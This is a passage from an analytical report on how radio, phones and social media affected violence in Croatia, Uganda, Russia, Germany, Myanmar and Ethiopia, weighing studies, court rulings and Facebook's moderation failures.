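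Only 16 of the 139 villages picked up the Serbian stations, so the estimate depends on a few places. The researchers found a somewhat smaller effect when they used calculated signal strength in 417 villages, and the final version that DellaVigna and colleagues published in 2014 reaches the same conclusions. Neither version measures violence. By the researchers' estimate, only 3 to 4 per cent of the Croats exposed to Serbian radio changed their vote because of it, and voting for a nationalist is a much smaller step than attacking a neighbour. Still, the case shows that one side's propaganda can make the other side more nationalist without anyone intending it, an effect that researchers would miss if they studied only the intended audience.

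Broadcasts can also reduce violence. The Lord's Resistance Army (LRA), a rebel group under Joseph Kony, began its war in northern Uganda in the late 1980s and recruited largely by abducting children. After a military offensive in 2008 drove it into the remote borderlands of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, South Sudan and the Central African Republic, the United Nations and aid groups helped local radio stations broadcast appeals to its fighters. Parents and former fighters promised them they would be welcome at home, and announcers explained how to surrender safely and how the amnesty worked.

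Armand, Atwell and Gomes (2020), in *The Reach of Radio*, measured the effect by combining the hills method with the gradual spread of the stations. They divided the region into squares about 14 kilometres across and compared each square with itself as messaging changed from 2008 to 2015. Defections rose with more messaging, while deaths, attacks on civilians and clashes with security forces fell. According to *Rebel radio* (2020), a summary from the American Economic Association, the broadcasts prevented about 1,151 deaths and accounted for 297 of the 2,073 fighters and captives who returned.

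The totals are less certain than the direction of the effect. *The Reach of Radio* (Armand, Atwell and Gomes, 2018), an earlier version of the work, put the deaths prevented at 2,222 to 2,586 and the returnees at 520, about twice the published figures. It found that an extra 20 minutes of messaging a day reduced deaths by 3 per cent, while more than an hour a day reduced them by almost 15 per cent. The LRA also looted more, because it had lost men and had to struggle to survive. Fighters also move between the squares being compared. If a band left an area with strong reception and killed people elsewhere, the comparison would count some of those deaths as prevented.

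Most of these listeners already had good reasons to leave. Many had been forced to join, and their main worries were whether the army would shoot them and whether their families would take them back. The broadcasts addressed both worries. In a survey of former fighters in the Congo, 67 per cent said the messages had influenced their decision to return. The messages worked better when the price of cotton rose and less well when the price of groundnut oil rose, which suggests that fighters weighed the appeals against what they could earn in and out of the group.

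There is also a little evidence about targeting from the LRA campaign. Researchers writing for Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for the public, report that the appeals worked best when they were aimed at particular commanders, for example with recordings or photographs from their families. This is a lesson from their own fieldwork, and no controlled comparison supports it. Hearing from family may also have mattered more than the choice of recipient, and a stranger could not have supplied that, even with detailed knowledge of the commander. Armand and colleagues also cite a study in South Sudan in which the broadcasts made civilians who overheard them more anxious about an LRA attack.

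### Mobile phones and the problem of reporting

Radio sends one message to many people, whereas phones let people talk to each other, so phones could help both the organisers of violence and their opponents. In *Technology and Collective Action*, Pierskalla and Hollenbach (2013) argued that phones make it easier for armed groups to coordinate and keep their members in line. They combined maps of phone coverage across Africa with the locations of organised violence, and found that coverage made violence substantially more likely. The association held when they followed the same places over time and when they used instrumental variables, a technique that isolates differences in coverage that violence could not have caused.

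In Iraq, by contrast, Jacob Shapiro and Nils Weidmann found that insurgent attacks fell where phone coverage expanded. Their *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?* (2015) followed the growth of the Iraqi phone network from 2004 to 2009. They suggest that phones let civilians pass on tips about insurgents without being seen near a police station, and let the security forces listen in on calls. Where a strong army is hunting the rebels and can act on tips, these advantages may outweigh the help that phones give the rebels, but much of rural Africa had no such army.

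The two studies also relied on different records, which may explain part of the disagreement. Data on African conflicts come largely from news reports, and phones affect what reporters learn. Suppose two districts have ten attacks each, and journalists hear of five in the district without phones but eight in the one where witnesses can call. The data will then show 60 per cent more violence in the district with phones. The Iraq data come from American and allied forces, who logged attacks on their own soldiers whether or not a witness could phone a newspaper.

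Weidmann's *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data* (2016) tests whether phone coverage makes violence more likely to be reported. For Afghanistan, it compares a news-based dataset with the American military's own records. Incidents in the military's records were more likely to appear in the news-based data if they happened within phone coverage. Weidmann also proposed a check for places without a second set of records. Journalists rarely miss an attack that kills many people, so if phones cause violence, the association should be as strong for the deadliest attacks as for minor ones. In data from Africa, it weakened as attacks grew deadlier, and he concluded that better reporting explained a substantial part of it.

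The same reporting problem affects any study that compares phone or internet coverage with counts of violence, including Tuuli Tähtinen's work on Myanmar. It also affects studies of internet shutdowns in India, where recorded violence may fall partly because witnesses could not post about it. The error usually shows when recorded small incidents increase with coverage but large ones do not, or when newspaper counts rise but police and hospital counts do not.

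The LRA study probably has the opposite bias. Invisible Children, an American aid group, helped build the radio stations and run the database of LRA attacks. If it learned of more attacks near the stations, those areas would look more violent than they were, so better reporting cannot explain why Armand and colleagues found fewer deaths there.

The effect of phones may also differ from place to place because economic conditions do. In *Liberation Technology* (2020), Manacorda and Tesei found that phone coverage in Africa from 1998 to 2012 increased protest during economic downturns, when people had more to complain about and less to lose. Most protests are peaceful, so this is evidence about gathering more than about killing, but it does suggest that phones amplify existing grievances.

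### VKontakte, Facebook and hate crime

Social media combine the reach of radio with the two-way contact of phones. Hills do not block them as they block radio signals, so researchers cannot use terrain to compare places with and without access. People also choose whether to join, so towns with many users differ from towns with few in age, income, education and other ways. Researchers have therefore had to find other chance differences in social media use to estimate its effect on violence.

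*Social Media and Xenophobia* (Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues, 2019) compares hate crimes in Russian cities that had an early start on VKontakte, the country's largest social network, with those in otherwise similar cities. Pavel Durov launched the network in 2006 while he was at St Petersburg State University, and its first users were students there. Cities that happened to have sent more students to the university in his years than in the years just before or after got this early start, and they still had more users years later.

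A study of VKontakte, the Russian social network, found that it increased ethnic hate crime only in cities where nationalism was already strong, measured by the vote for a nationalist party in 2003, before the network existed. The effect was larger for crimes with several attackers than for crimes by one person, so the network probably helped people who shared a hatred find one another. A national survey also suggested that it had made young and less educated people more hostile to other ethnic groups.

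Social networks, like newspapers, can bring to light crimes that would otherwise go unrecorded. That would inflate the estimated effect, but probably in every city, so the absence of an effect in less nationalist cities is some evidence against this error. The remaining weakness is the assumption that having more students in Durov's years changed nothing else in a city that could affect hate crime.

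In *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, Müller and Schwarz (2021) asked whether attacks on refugees in Germany rose more in towns with heavy Facebook use at times when hostility to refugees on Facebook was high. They used a list of 3,335 incidents kept by two German organisations that support refugees and oppose racism. They measured hostility by counting posts about refugees on the Facebook page of Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), a far-right party. They measured ordinary Facebook use by counting local followers of the page for Nutella, a chocolate spread with no obvious connection to politics.

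When posts about refugees surged, attacks on refugees rose more in towns with many Facebook users. This link largely disappeared in weeks when Facebook or the local internet broke down, even though the news continued. That is good evidence that Facebook contributed to the attacks, and that the link wasn't just the result of the same news prompting both the posts and the attacks. The outages don't show how Facebook contributed, because they both hide hateful posts and keep people who already want to attack a refugee hostel from contacting each other online. Most of the incidents damaged property and injured no one, so the study provides little evidence about mass killing.

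In *From Hashtag to Hate Crime* (2023), Müller and Schwarz found a similar pattern in the United States. Twitter first took off at a festival in Austin, Texas, in 2007, and early users from the festival brought some counties into the network. Those counties had larger increases in hate crimes against Muslims once Donald Trump began his presidential campaign. Before then, they had not had more such crimes than other counties, so Twitter alone did not cause the increase.

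If hostile posts add to hate crime, removing them should reduce it. Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), which took full effect in January 2018, provided a test. It requires large platforms to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint and allows fines of up to 50 million euros. Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (2022), compared towns with many far-right Facebook users to towns with few, before and after the law. Posts about refugees became less inflammatory, and hate crimes against refugees fell by about 1 per cent for every standard deviation higher a town's far-right social media use was.

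That is a small effect. If two towns would each have had 100 attacks without the law, and one was a standard deviation above the other in far-right Facebook use, the law would have prevented about one more attack in that town. The comparison cannot show how many attacks the law prevented nationally, because it leaves out any effect that was equal in every town. It also relies on attacks having followed similar trends in the towns before 2018. Attacks on refugees in Germany had been falling since 2016, and they may have fallen most where they had been most common. The NetzDG study is still the best evidence so far that removing content prevents some hate crime, but nobody has run a comparable test in a country close to civil war.

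An experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina gives a reason to doubt that cutting people off from social media entirely would help. In *Testing the Effects of Facebook Usage in an Ethnically Polarized Setting* (2021), Asimovic, Nagler and colleagues asked a random half of a group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for a week in July 2019. That week included the anniversary of the 1995 Srebrenica genocide, in which Bosnian Serb forces killed about 8,000 Muslim men and boys. The researchers expected the people who left Facebook to think better of other ethnic groups, but those people thought worse of other groups than the people who stayed.

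The difference came mainly from people who had little offline contact with other groups. They may have met members of those groups mostly on Facebook, so leaving it left them with only their own community in a week when everyone around them was remembering the war. When members of the same team repeated the experiment in Cyprus, another divided society, they found no overall effect, so the Bosnian result may not hold elsewhere. Both experiments measured attitudes over a short period, and the participants had agreed to leave Facebook for money, which people organising violence would have been unlikely to do.

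### When exposure raised violence

The most consistent finding is that hostile media do the most harm where people are already hostile. VKontakte and German Facebook fit this pattern, and Danning's review describes two more examples. Broadband internet increased racial hate crime in the United States only in areas with more racism. In Nazi Germany, antisemitic radio led to more denunciations of Jews in places with a long history of antisemitism and fewer in places without one, opposite effects that a national average can hide.

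Prior hostility was common in Rwanda too, yet the effect of RTLM still varied. Where the share of household heads with some primary schooling was one standard deviation higher (about six percentage points), the effect of full coverage was roughly half as large. Yanagizawa-Drott thinks this is because people who could read had other sources of information, since Rwanda had at least 30 independent newspapers. The broadcasts also had a smaller effect on violence by ordinary civilians where Tutsi made up a larger share of the population, perhaps because attacking them looked riskier. The effect on militia violence did not shrink in the same way.

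Official backing probably made RTLM's message more effective. Listeners had every reason to believe its claim that the killing of Tutsi would go unpunished, because the people in charge of the army and police supported the station. Most of the killers Straus interviewed denied that radio had led them to take part, but the minority who said it had incited them described the broadcasts as conveying what the authorities wanted. An anonymous account can copy the tone of such a message, but it can't convey official backing unless it successfully impersonates an official.

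Broadcasting also let people know that their neighbours had heard the same thing. In Yanagizawa-Drott's data, militia violence hardly changed at low levels of coverage, then rose sharply once most of a village could receive the signal, although the margins of error are wide. This is what one would expect if people join when they think others will. Someone who receives a private, personalised message doesn't learn from it what his neighbours have heard. Tailoring might therefore make a message more convincing but less effective at gathering a crowd.

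Exposure to a medium did not raise violence, and sometimes reduced it, where the medium gave people a safer choice or strengthened those who wanted to stop the fighting. Radio messages told fighters in the Lord's Resistance Army (LRA) how to leave, and mobile phones let Iraqi civilians report insurgents at less risk. The phones might have had the opposite effect if the police had been on the insurgents' side.

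It is therefore risky to apply a figure from one case to another. The estimate that RTLM caused 10 per cent of the violence comes from a genocide that a government was organising, with militias already in place, so it is not a guide to how much violence online messages would cause in a riot or a civil war. It also measures the effect of RTLM reaching villages that would not otherwise hear it, whereas AI-written propaganda will often reach people who already receive plenty of propaganda from other sources.

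## Facebook and the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar

The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim minority from Rakhine State, in the west of mainly Buddhist Myanmar. In 2017, Myanmar's army killed about 10,000 of them and drove more than 700,000 into Bangladesh. At the same time, it was secretly running a network of Facebook pages that spread hatred of them. Because the army was behind both, the posts and the killings would have coincided even if the posts had made no difference. Any estimate of Facebook's part in the violence has to account for this.

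### Cheap phones and the first riots

Myanmar began to leave nearly five decades of military rule in 2011, when only 0.23 per cent of its people were online. The government then opened the phone market, and two foreign operators, Telenor and Ooredoo, entered it in 2014. *The Role of Social Media in Fomenting Violence* (Rio, 2020) reports that a SIM card cost the equivalent of 200 dollars at the start of that year, more than the average household spent in a month, and that competition cut the price to about 1.50 dollars. By 2017, the country had more active SIM cards than people. Smartphones came with the Facebook app already installed, and shop clerks set up accounts for a small fee. Most content in the local languages was on Facebook, so few people used the rest of the internet.

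Myanmar had communal riots before Facebook was widely used. In 2012, Buddhists and Rohingya fought each other in Rakhine after the alleged rape and murder of a Buddhist woman there. Anti-Muslim riots broke out in the town of Meiktila and the West Bago region in 2013, a year before SIM cards became affordable. Buddhist nationalists were already spreading their ideas through sermons, pamphlets, books and DVDs. Ma Ba Tha, the organisation that came to lead the movement, had a strong local presence and reportedly more than 100,000 members.

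The best example of a post setting off a mob is from Mandalay, the country's second city. In July 2014, a false accusation spread on Facebook that the Muslim owner of a tea shop had raped a Buddhist employee. Wirathu, one of the movement's leading monks, shared it with his many followers, and two men, one Buddhist and one Muslim, died in the riots that followed. The authorities imposed a curfew and blocked Facebook within days of each other, and the city calmed down, but this doesn't show that the block worked. Wirathu also had an organisation and a reputation that an anonymous account would have lacked.

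### The army's campaign and its hidden pages

The army attacked Rohingya villages in two waves. The first began in October 2016 and forced about 87,000 people to flee. The second began on 25 August 2017, after a Rohingya insurgent group attacked police and army posts. Soldiers shot men and boys, raped women and girls, burned villages, and later bulldozed some of the ruins. They wholly or partly destroyed about 392 villages, according to *The ICJ Has Ruled on Myanmar’s Genocide. What About Facebook?* (Solomon, 2026). The government said these were counter-terrorism operations.

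The army had prepared its online campaign for years. It taught social media at its officer academy as part of information warfare. A 2018 *New York Times* investigation found that as many as 700 people worked in shifts, producing content, watching what others posted and harassing critics. Some of the output went through official pages, including that of the commander-in-chief's office, which had about 2.9 million followers.

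Other pages hid their connection to the army. Many looked like entertainment pages and mixed occasional propaganda with celebrity gossip or health and beauty tips. The gossip attracted readers who had not chosen to follow the army and had no reason to suspect the source of the political posts. The IIMM, a United Nations body that collects evidence of crimes in Myanmar, later studied 43 such pages in *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024). Its investigators found that identical material often appeared on several pages, sometimes within minutes, as Dawn (2024) reported. Someone who followed two or three of the pages could easily have taken the repetition for confirmation from independent sources.

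Between July and December 2017, 36 of the pages carried more than 10,000 items of hate speech. That is about 54 a day, or one or two per page, which a small team of writers can produce. AI could have replaced many of the army's 700 staff, but a text generator would not have supplied the millions of followers, who were the more valuable part of the operation.

About 18 million people in Myanmar used Facebook in August 2017, and they were younger, more urban and better educated than the rest of the population. That made Facebook much more useful to an army seeking the country's approval for its actions than to anyone trying to recruit attackers in the villages of northern Rakhine. The army and Ma Ba Tha also targeted smaller audiences, using paid advertisements aimed by location, age, gender and interests, and Facebook groups for individual townships.

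One episode looks like a direct attempt to start riots. In September 2017, while soldiers were burning villages in Rakhine, Buddhists across the country received warnings on Facebook Messenger that Muslims were about to attack, and Muslims received warnings of a Buddhist attack on the same day. Rio reports that civil society groups believed the army was behind the messages. In an open letter to Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in April 2018, several of those groups wrote that the messages caused widespread fear and at least three violent incidents. Three incidents are few for a rumour that reached the whole country at a time of extreme tension. Fear of attack can draw people into a riot, as it did in Nigeria, but here most people who received the warning evidently stayed at home. Local leaders may have prevented violence in some places, so one episode can't show how dangerous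 such messages are.

### The investigations and Facebook's removals

The UN Human Rights Council set up a fact-finding mission on Myanmar in 2017. In March 2018, its chairman told reporters that social media had played a "determining role" in the violence. The mission's report later that year was more cautious. It described Facebook as a "useful instrument" for spreading hate in a country where, for most users, Facebook was the internet. The mission had thoroughly documented the hatred and the killing but had not measured the link between them, and its report called for an independent study of how far posts had led to offline violence.

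Facebook commissioned its own review from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility, which published it in November 2018. According to *Facebook, Telegram, and the Ongoing Struggle Against Online Hate Speech* (Crystal, 2023), the review concluded that the company had not done enough to stop people using the platform to incite violence offline. In early 2015, only two of Facebook's moderators spoke Burmese. Many people in Myanmar also typed in Zawgyi, a local way of encoding Burmese letters that Facebook's translation tool could not read, so moderators often saw badly garbled translations. These failures explain why hateful posts stayed up, but they don't show how the posts affected readers.

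In August 2018, on the day the UN mission published its main findings, Facebook banned the commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, along with other officers and organisations. Almost 12 million people followed the pages and accounts it removed that day. In four rounds during 2018 and 2019, it also took down 593 pages, 32 groups and 226 accounts that had hidden who ran them. These removals came a year or more after the worst of the killing, so we can't tell from them whether acting earlier would have saved lives.

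After the military coup of February 2021, Facebook removed several well-known pro-army propagandists, but they moved to services with looser rules, chiefly Telegram. One of their channels had more than 73,000 subscribers in August 2022 and regularly published the names and personal details of people it accused of supporting the resistance. Crystal reports that the authorities arrested some of the people named soon afterwards. The posts had become a way to identify people for the security forces to arrest, which doesn't require persuading anyone to hate.

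### Testing whether Facebook caused the violence

If Facebook had turned its users against minorities, they should have been more hostile than other people. Samet, Arriola and Matanock (2025), in *Social Media Alone Isn't Making Us More Intolerant*, tested this with a representative survey of 4,280 people across all 14 of Myanmar's states and regions in 2018. Interviewers asked whether it was acceptable to work with, live near or marry someone of a different ethnicity or religion. Intolerance was high throughout the country, but Facebook users were less intolerant than non-users. Among people who were online, more frequent Facebook users were no more intolerant than less frequent ones.

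The comparison between users and non-users is weak evidence, because users were younger, more urban and better educated. Suppose non-users average 60 on a 100-point scale of hostility, and users would have averaged 50 without Facebook because of their age and schooling. If Facebook adds 4 points, users average 54 and still look more tolerant than non-users, even though Facebook has made them more hostile. The finding about frequent use is harder to dismiss, though frequent users may have been younger and better educated too. Users also passed on what they read to relatives and friends without accounts, which would shrink the difference between the two groups without making the propaganda any less harmful.

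The questions measured general tolerance, but the army's propaganda was about one group, the Rohingya. A Buddhist in Yangon, the largest city, might have been happy to work with a Christian and still have thought that the Rohingya were foreigners whom the army was right to expel. Samet and colleagues therefore have good evidence that Facebook did not make its users broadly intolerant, but much less evidence on whether it increased support for the campaign in Rakhine.

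Tähtinen (2021), in *When Facebook is the internet*, studied violence rather than attitudes. Since people in Myanmar went online mainly through Facebook, Tähtinen used mobile phone coverage as a proxy for access to it, and compared places with different coverage around a sudden change in Facebook's availability. The 2021 version found that Facebook reduced the occurrence of conflict on average. The effect differed between regions, however, and inflammatory content may have escalated conflict where ethnic tensions were especially high. The 2024 version instead finds no general effect on conflict, and suggestive evidence of an effect only around the Rohingya crisis.

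The change between versions is a reason not to rely on the earlier claim that Facebook made Myanmar more peaceful. Both versions are consistent with Facebook causing harm where hostility was already greatest, which is also where VKontakte raised hate crime in Russia. Reporting bias is unlikely to explain the lack of a general effect, because violence is usually reported more where there is phone coverage. Northern Rakhine may be an exception, since the army kept most journalists out. Phone coverage is also an imperfect proxy for exposure to Facebook, because people with a signal could make calls as well as read posts, and people without one could hear about posts from neighbours.

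Comparing places could also miss Facebook's effect, which is a particularly serious problem in Myanmar. Suppose propaganda on Facebook made the public more willing to accept the expulsion of the Rohingya, and the generals went further because they expected no opposition at home. Soldiers would then have attacked villages with and without phone coverage, since their orders came from headquarters. A study comparing the two sets of villages would find no difference, even though Facebook had made the whole campaign worse.

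The UN investigators and the quantitative studies could both be right, because they examined different things. The investigators examined the army's use of Facebook and found that it had tried to dehumanise the Rohingya and justify the operations. Samet and colleagues, and Tähtinen, examined whether people and places with more Facebook were more hostile or more violent, and mostly found that they were not. An army can benefit greatly from a platform that has little effect on the average user's opinion of other groups, by making its own account of events the dominant one and frightening critics into silence. Rio, who believes the campaigns helped to make the crackdown possible, points out that public opinion in 2017 overwhelmingly supported the army's use of force.

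But the army might have had that support anyway, because state media, monks and religious organisations were telling people much the same thing offline. The army had also carried out similar campaigns against the Rohingya in 1978 and 1991–92, each of which drove some 200,000 or more people into Bangladesh. Those campaigns are the strongest evidence that the generals did not need Facebook to decide on an expulsion. Facebook may still have affected how far they went in 2017, when the army killed far more people. Most likely, Facebook made the campaign politically easier at home without determining whether it took place.

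### Killing by an army

Soldiers carried out most of the killing. An army can overcome the collective-action problem without propaganda, because it can order its men to a village and punish those who refuse. Propaganda may still make soldiers crueller or more willing to obey. In Uppsala's data, this kind of killing counts as one-sided violence by a government, a different category from the riots and civil wars that the claim of an increase is about.

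The killings of the Rohingya are weak evidence that online hatred produces murderous mobs, because security forces killed about 10,000 people. A false post did help bring out a crowd in the Mandalay riot, where two people died. The Rohingya case is also weak evidence about how rebels raise forces, since the propaganda came from the state and its allies, and the state did not need Facebook to raise an army.

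Some civilian men from the Rakhine Buddhist community joined soldiers in attacks on Rohingya villages, and Crystal takes this as a sign of what online messages can do. But these men also had a history of fighting with their Rohingya neighbours going back to 2012, and the soldiers beside them made it clear that nobody would punish them. In Rwanda, the presence of militias and officials strongly affected whether ordinary men joined in, and the presence of soldiers could easily have had the same effect here. Better evidence would come from checking whether, among Rakhine villages close to the attacks, more men joined from those with a phone signal than from those without.

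Myanmar is more relevant to the danger that governments with the means to kill will find it easier to win public approval for killing. Few governments can spare hundreds of officers to run entertainment pages. If AI lets a dozen people do that work, more governments could try it. That would be a reason to expect worse atrocities by states, but it would not shift violence toward mobs or rebel groups.

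### The World Court and the lawsuits against Meta

In 2019, The Gambia, a mainly Muslim country in West Africa, brought a case against Myanmar at the International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states. On 19 November 2026, the judges ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya in northern Rakhine. It was the court's first finding that a state had committed genocide. According to ABC News' *In a landmark judgment, top UN court says Myanmar committed genocide* (2026), the court ordered Myanmar to let the refugees return safely, prosecute those responsible and pay compensation, in an amount the court will set later. The ruling is binding, but if Myanmar doesn't comply, the court can only report this to the UN Security Council. Myanmar's presidential spokeswoman called the ruling unfair, AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide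 ruling 'not fair'* (2026) reported the next day.

In the International Court of Justice's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the Facebook pages mattered mainly as evidence of intent. Genocide requires an intention to destroy a group, in whole or in part, and the judges had to infer this from what the army did. They drew that inference partly from the background, which included hate speech, discriminatory laws, earlier military operations and the forced displacement of the Rohingya. They also looked at the army's choice of targets, the sexual violence and the scale of the attacks. The judges concluded that the army's hate campaign and the discriminatory laws had "created an atmosphere that was conducive to the violence".

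The judges voted fourteen to one to reject The Gambia's separate claim that the posts were direct and public incitement to genocide. They accepted that the posts encouraged hatred and violence, but were not convinced that the army made them with the specific intent to destroy the Rohingya or that the posts directly called for genocide. This ruling was about the legal meaning of incitement and does not imply that the posts were harmless. The finding about a conducive atmosphere does not include an estimate of how many people would have lived without the posts, and courts do not need one to hold a state responsible.

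The World Court can't rule on companies, so it made no finding on the conduct of Meta, Facebook's parent company. Refugees had sued Meta in the United States for 150 billion dollars in late 2021, according to The Jakarta Post's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* (2024). They argued that Facebook's recommendation algorithms were a defective product and that the company had been negligent. A federal judge in California dismissed the case because they had filed it after the two-year time limit, according to MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out Lawsuit Against Meta Over Rohingya Genocide*.

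In April 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal for a different reason. It held that Meta was protected by Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields websites from liability for what their users post. The published ruling, *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026), includes a complaint that courts have strayed from the statute's original meaning and created an "all-purpose liability shield" for platforms. In *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*, Goldman (2026) objected that the judges had raised the issue themselves when they could have ruled on the time limit. Two of the refugees then asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Meta opposed the request in June 2026. Both dismissals rest on legal grounds that apply whatever Facebook did in Myanmar, so neither court had to decide whether Facebook's algorithms contributed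 to the violence.

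## Facebook and ethnic violence in Ethiopia

Ethiopia is a federation whose regions mostly follow ethnic lines. The Oromo and the Amhara are its largest ethnic groups. A party from the much smaller Tigrayan minority, the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), dominated the national government from 1991 until Abiy Ahmed became prime minister in 2018. Over the next four years, Ethiopia had two outbreaks of communal violence in Oromia, its most populous region, and a civil war in Tigray. Crowds and armies both killed people while hateful posts circulated on Facebook, so the two kinds of violence can be compared within one country, unlike in Myanmar, where an army did most of the killing.

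### Two outbreaks in Oromia

Late on 22 October 2019, Jawar Mohammed, an Oromo activist with more than a million Facebook followers, posted that the police were trying to remove the bodyguards the government had given him. The police denied it. Supporters soon gathered outside his house in Addis Ababa, and protests across Oromia turned into attacks between ethnic and religious groups. The Guardian's *Facebook’s role in Myanmar and Ethiopia under new scrutiny* gives a death toll of 81. Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed later put it at 86 and said that most had died in clashes between civilians.

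The retired runner Haile Gebrselassie blamed the violence on "fake news" on Facebook, The Guardian reported. His opinion is weak evidence, but how quickly the crowd formed suggests that the post brought it out. The post told Jawar's admirers that he was in danger, so it did not have to make them hate another group. Because it came from Jawar himself, a stranger could not have had the same effect. A hate speech filter would probably have let it through. The post explains the crowd at the house better than it explains the killings, most of which happened in other towns. It is unclear who, if anyone, directed those attacks.

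The second outbreak began after gunmen killed the singer Hachalu Hundessa in Addis Ababa on 29 June 2020. His songs were anthems of the Oromo protest movement. Groups of attackers in Oromia killed Amhara and other minority residents and burned their homes and shops, and security forces shot protesters. Police put the death toll at 239. The Ethiopian Human Rights Commission, a state body, counted 123 deaths in its January 2021 report, which described attackers moving through towns with machetes and sticks while residents' calls to the local authorities went unanswered.

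Vice, whose investigation The Guardian quotes, claimed that hate speech on Facebook had "supercharged" the violence. But the government shut down the internet nationwide the morning after the murder and kept it off for about three weeks. Inside Ethiopia, accusations could therefore spread on Facebook for only about one night, while the attacks went on for days. Once the internet was off, organisers had to rely on phone calls, satellite television and word of mouth. The first posts may still have mattered, because a crowd already gathered can draw in more people without further messages. But posts can't have directed the later attacks, and the police's failure to protect people probably did more to prolong them.

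### War between armies

The war in Tigray grew out of a struggle over power. Abiy's government postponed the national election in 2020, Tigray's leaders held their own vote in defiance, and in November TPLF forces seized federal army bases in the region. Abiy responded with an offensive. Eritrean troops and forces from the neighbouring Amhara region fought on his side until a peace deal in November 2022. *Renewed fighting in northern Ethiopia effectively shatters peace deal* (Getachew and Muhumuza, 2026) reports that researchers at Ghent University estimated 500,000 civilian deaths. That figure includes deaths from famine and the collapse of health services.

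Organised bodies carried out the abuses that investigators documented. A joint report by Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, based on 427 interviews, attributed abuses in Western Tigray to civilian authorities and Amhara regional forces, with the acquiescence and possible participation of federal troops. The authorities also barred Tigrayans from speaking their language and from receiving aid. As in Myanmar, officials and soldiers could commit such abuses under orders, regardless of what they had read online.

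There were many posts, though, and Crystal writes that they came mostly from the government and its supporters. Some compared Tigrayans to a disease or to weeds. One activist's post urging the killing of "traitors" was shared nearly 1,400 times. In early November 2021, as Tigrayan forces advanced towards the capital, Facebook removed a post by Abiy that urged citizens to take up arms against the TPLF. Because Abiy was head of government, the post carried official backing, as RTLM's broadcasts had in Rwanda.

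Messages probably cause a larger share of the deaths in a mob attack than in a war. A crowd needs to know that something has happened and where to go, and a message can tell it both. An army depends less on such messages because it has commanders, wages and supply lines. Many of the deaths in the Tigray war also came from hunger and untreated illness.

Online hatred could contribute to far more deaths by slightly prolonging a war than by helping to cause a riot. On the highest official counts, the two outbreaks in Oromia killed 325 people. The Ghent estimate implies that the Tigray war killed an average of nearly 5,000 civilians a week. If online hatred had made a truce so unpopular that the war lasted one extra week, it would have contributed to about 15 times as many deaths as occurred in both outbreaks together. Nobody knows whether it prolonged the war, and looking only for mobs that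 formed after a post would miss this possibility.

### What Facebook knew

Much of what the public knows about Facebook's view of Ethiopia comes from documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked in 2021. By October 2020, the company had hired more speakers of Amharic and Oromo and built software to detect hate speech in both languages. Yet according to Crystal, the leaked documents indicate that in December 2020 it still had too few people who could read local posts, and that faults in the software had left it "largely blind to problems on [its] site". In March 2021, an internal report stated that armed groups in Ethiopia were using Facebook to incite violence against ethnic minorities, and that existing measures were not enough.

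The software is a classifier, a program that sorts posts into categories, in this case hateful and harmless. It learns from examples that people have labelled, and these are scarce in low-resource languages, meaning those with little text online. If a platform deletes only the posts its classifier scores as almost certainly hateful, and few posts receive such a score, the platform will delete very little.

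Facebook's published figures made this hard to see. The company reported that it found more than 97 per cent of the hate speech it acted on before any user complained. In 2021, its own researchers estimated that it was removing less than 5 per cent of all hate speech. Both figures can be correct. If users post 10,000 hateful messages and Facebook removes 400, including 390 that its software found before any user complained, it can report a rate of 97.5 per cent while 9,600 messages stay up. The reported and estimated rates were for the whole platform, and the removal rate in Ethiopia may well have been lower.

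By late 2021, Facebook could monitor four of Ethiopia's 85 languages, which may have left up to a quarter of the population uncovered. Meta, its parent company, lists Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya, the language of Tigray, among the languages it covers. *Facebook Posts ‘Led To My Dad’s Murder’* (Goldberg, 2026) reports a lower count of three from Foxglove, a British campaign group that supports a lawsuit against Meta over Ethiopia. Meta had about 25 moderators for Ethiopia in late 2022. It has said that less than 10 per cent of Ethiopians use Facebook, which is fewer than about 12 million people. If only 6 million used it, each moderator would have had about 240,000 users to cover.

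Outsiders found that Facebook's moderation failed even when they submitted or reported hateful material themselves. In June 2022, the campaign group Global Witness submitted 12 advertisements containing hate speech that Facebook had previously removed as violations, and Facebook approved all 12. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, reports that Ethiopian organisations in Meta's "trusted partner" scheme said the company was complacent when they reported harmful posts. One said Meta staff had told it that they were not "arbiters of truth". Gathimba also argues that Facebook preferred softer measures to deleting posts because it did not want to reduce engagement, the comments and shares it used to rank posts.

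The leaks are strong evidence that Facebook's staff knew about incitement in Ethiopia and knew their defences were failing, but much weaker evidence about any resulting deaths. Haugen was giving her judgement when she told the US Senate that engagement-based ranking was "literally fanning ethnic violence", and an internal warning that armed groups were posting incitement does not show how many readers acted on it.

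### The murder of Meareg Amare

Meareg Amare was a Tigrayan professor of chemistry at Bahir Dar University, in the Amhara region. In October 2021, Facebook posts falsely accused him of supporting and funding the TPLF, and gave his university department and home address. Other users denied the accusations. A day later, another post called for his death. Some commenters complained that the posts would only warn him, and urged people to act quickly.

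His son, Abrham Meareg, says he reported the posts repeatedly and got no answer. On 3 November, three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed the professor home and shot him dead. Eight days later, Facebook wrote to Abrham that the posts had broken its rules. Bahir Dar is an Amharic-speaking city and Facebook covered Amharic, so a lack of language coverage can't easily explain the delay.

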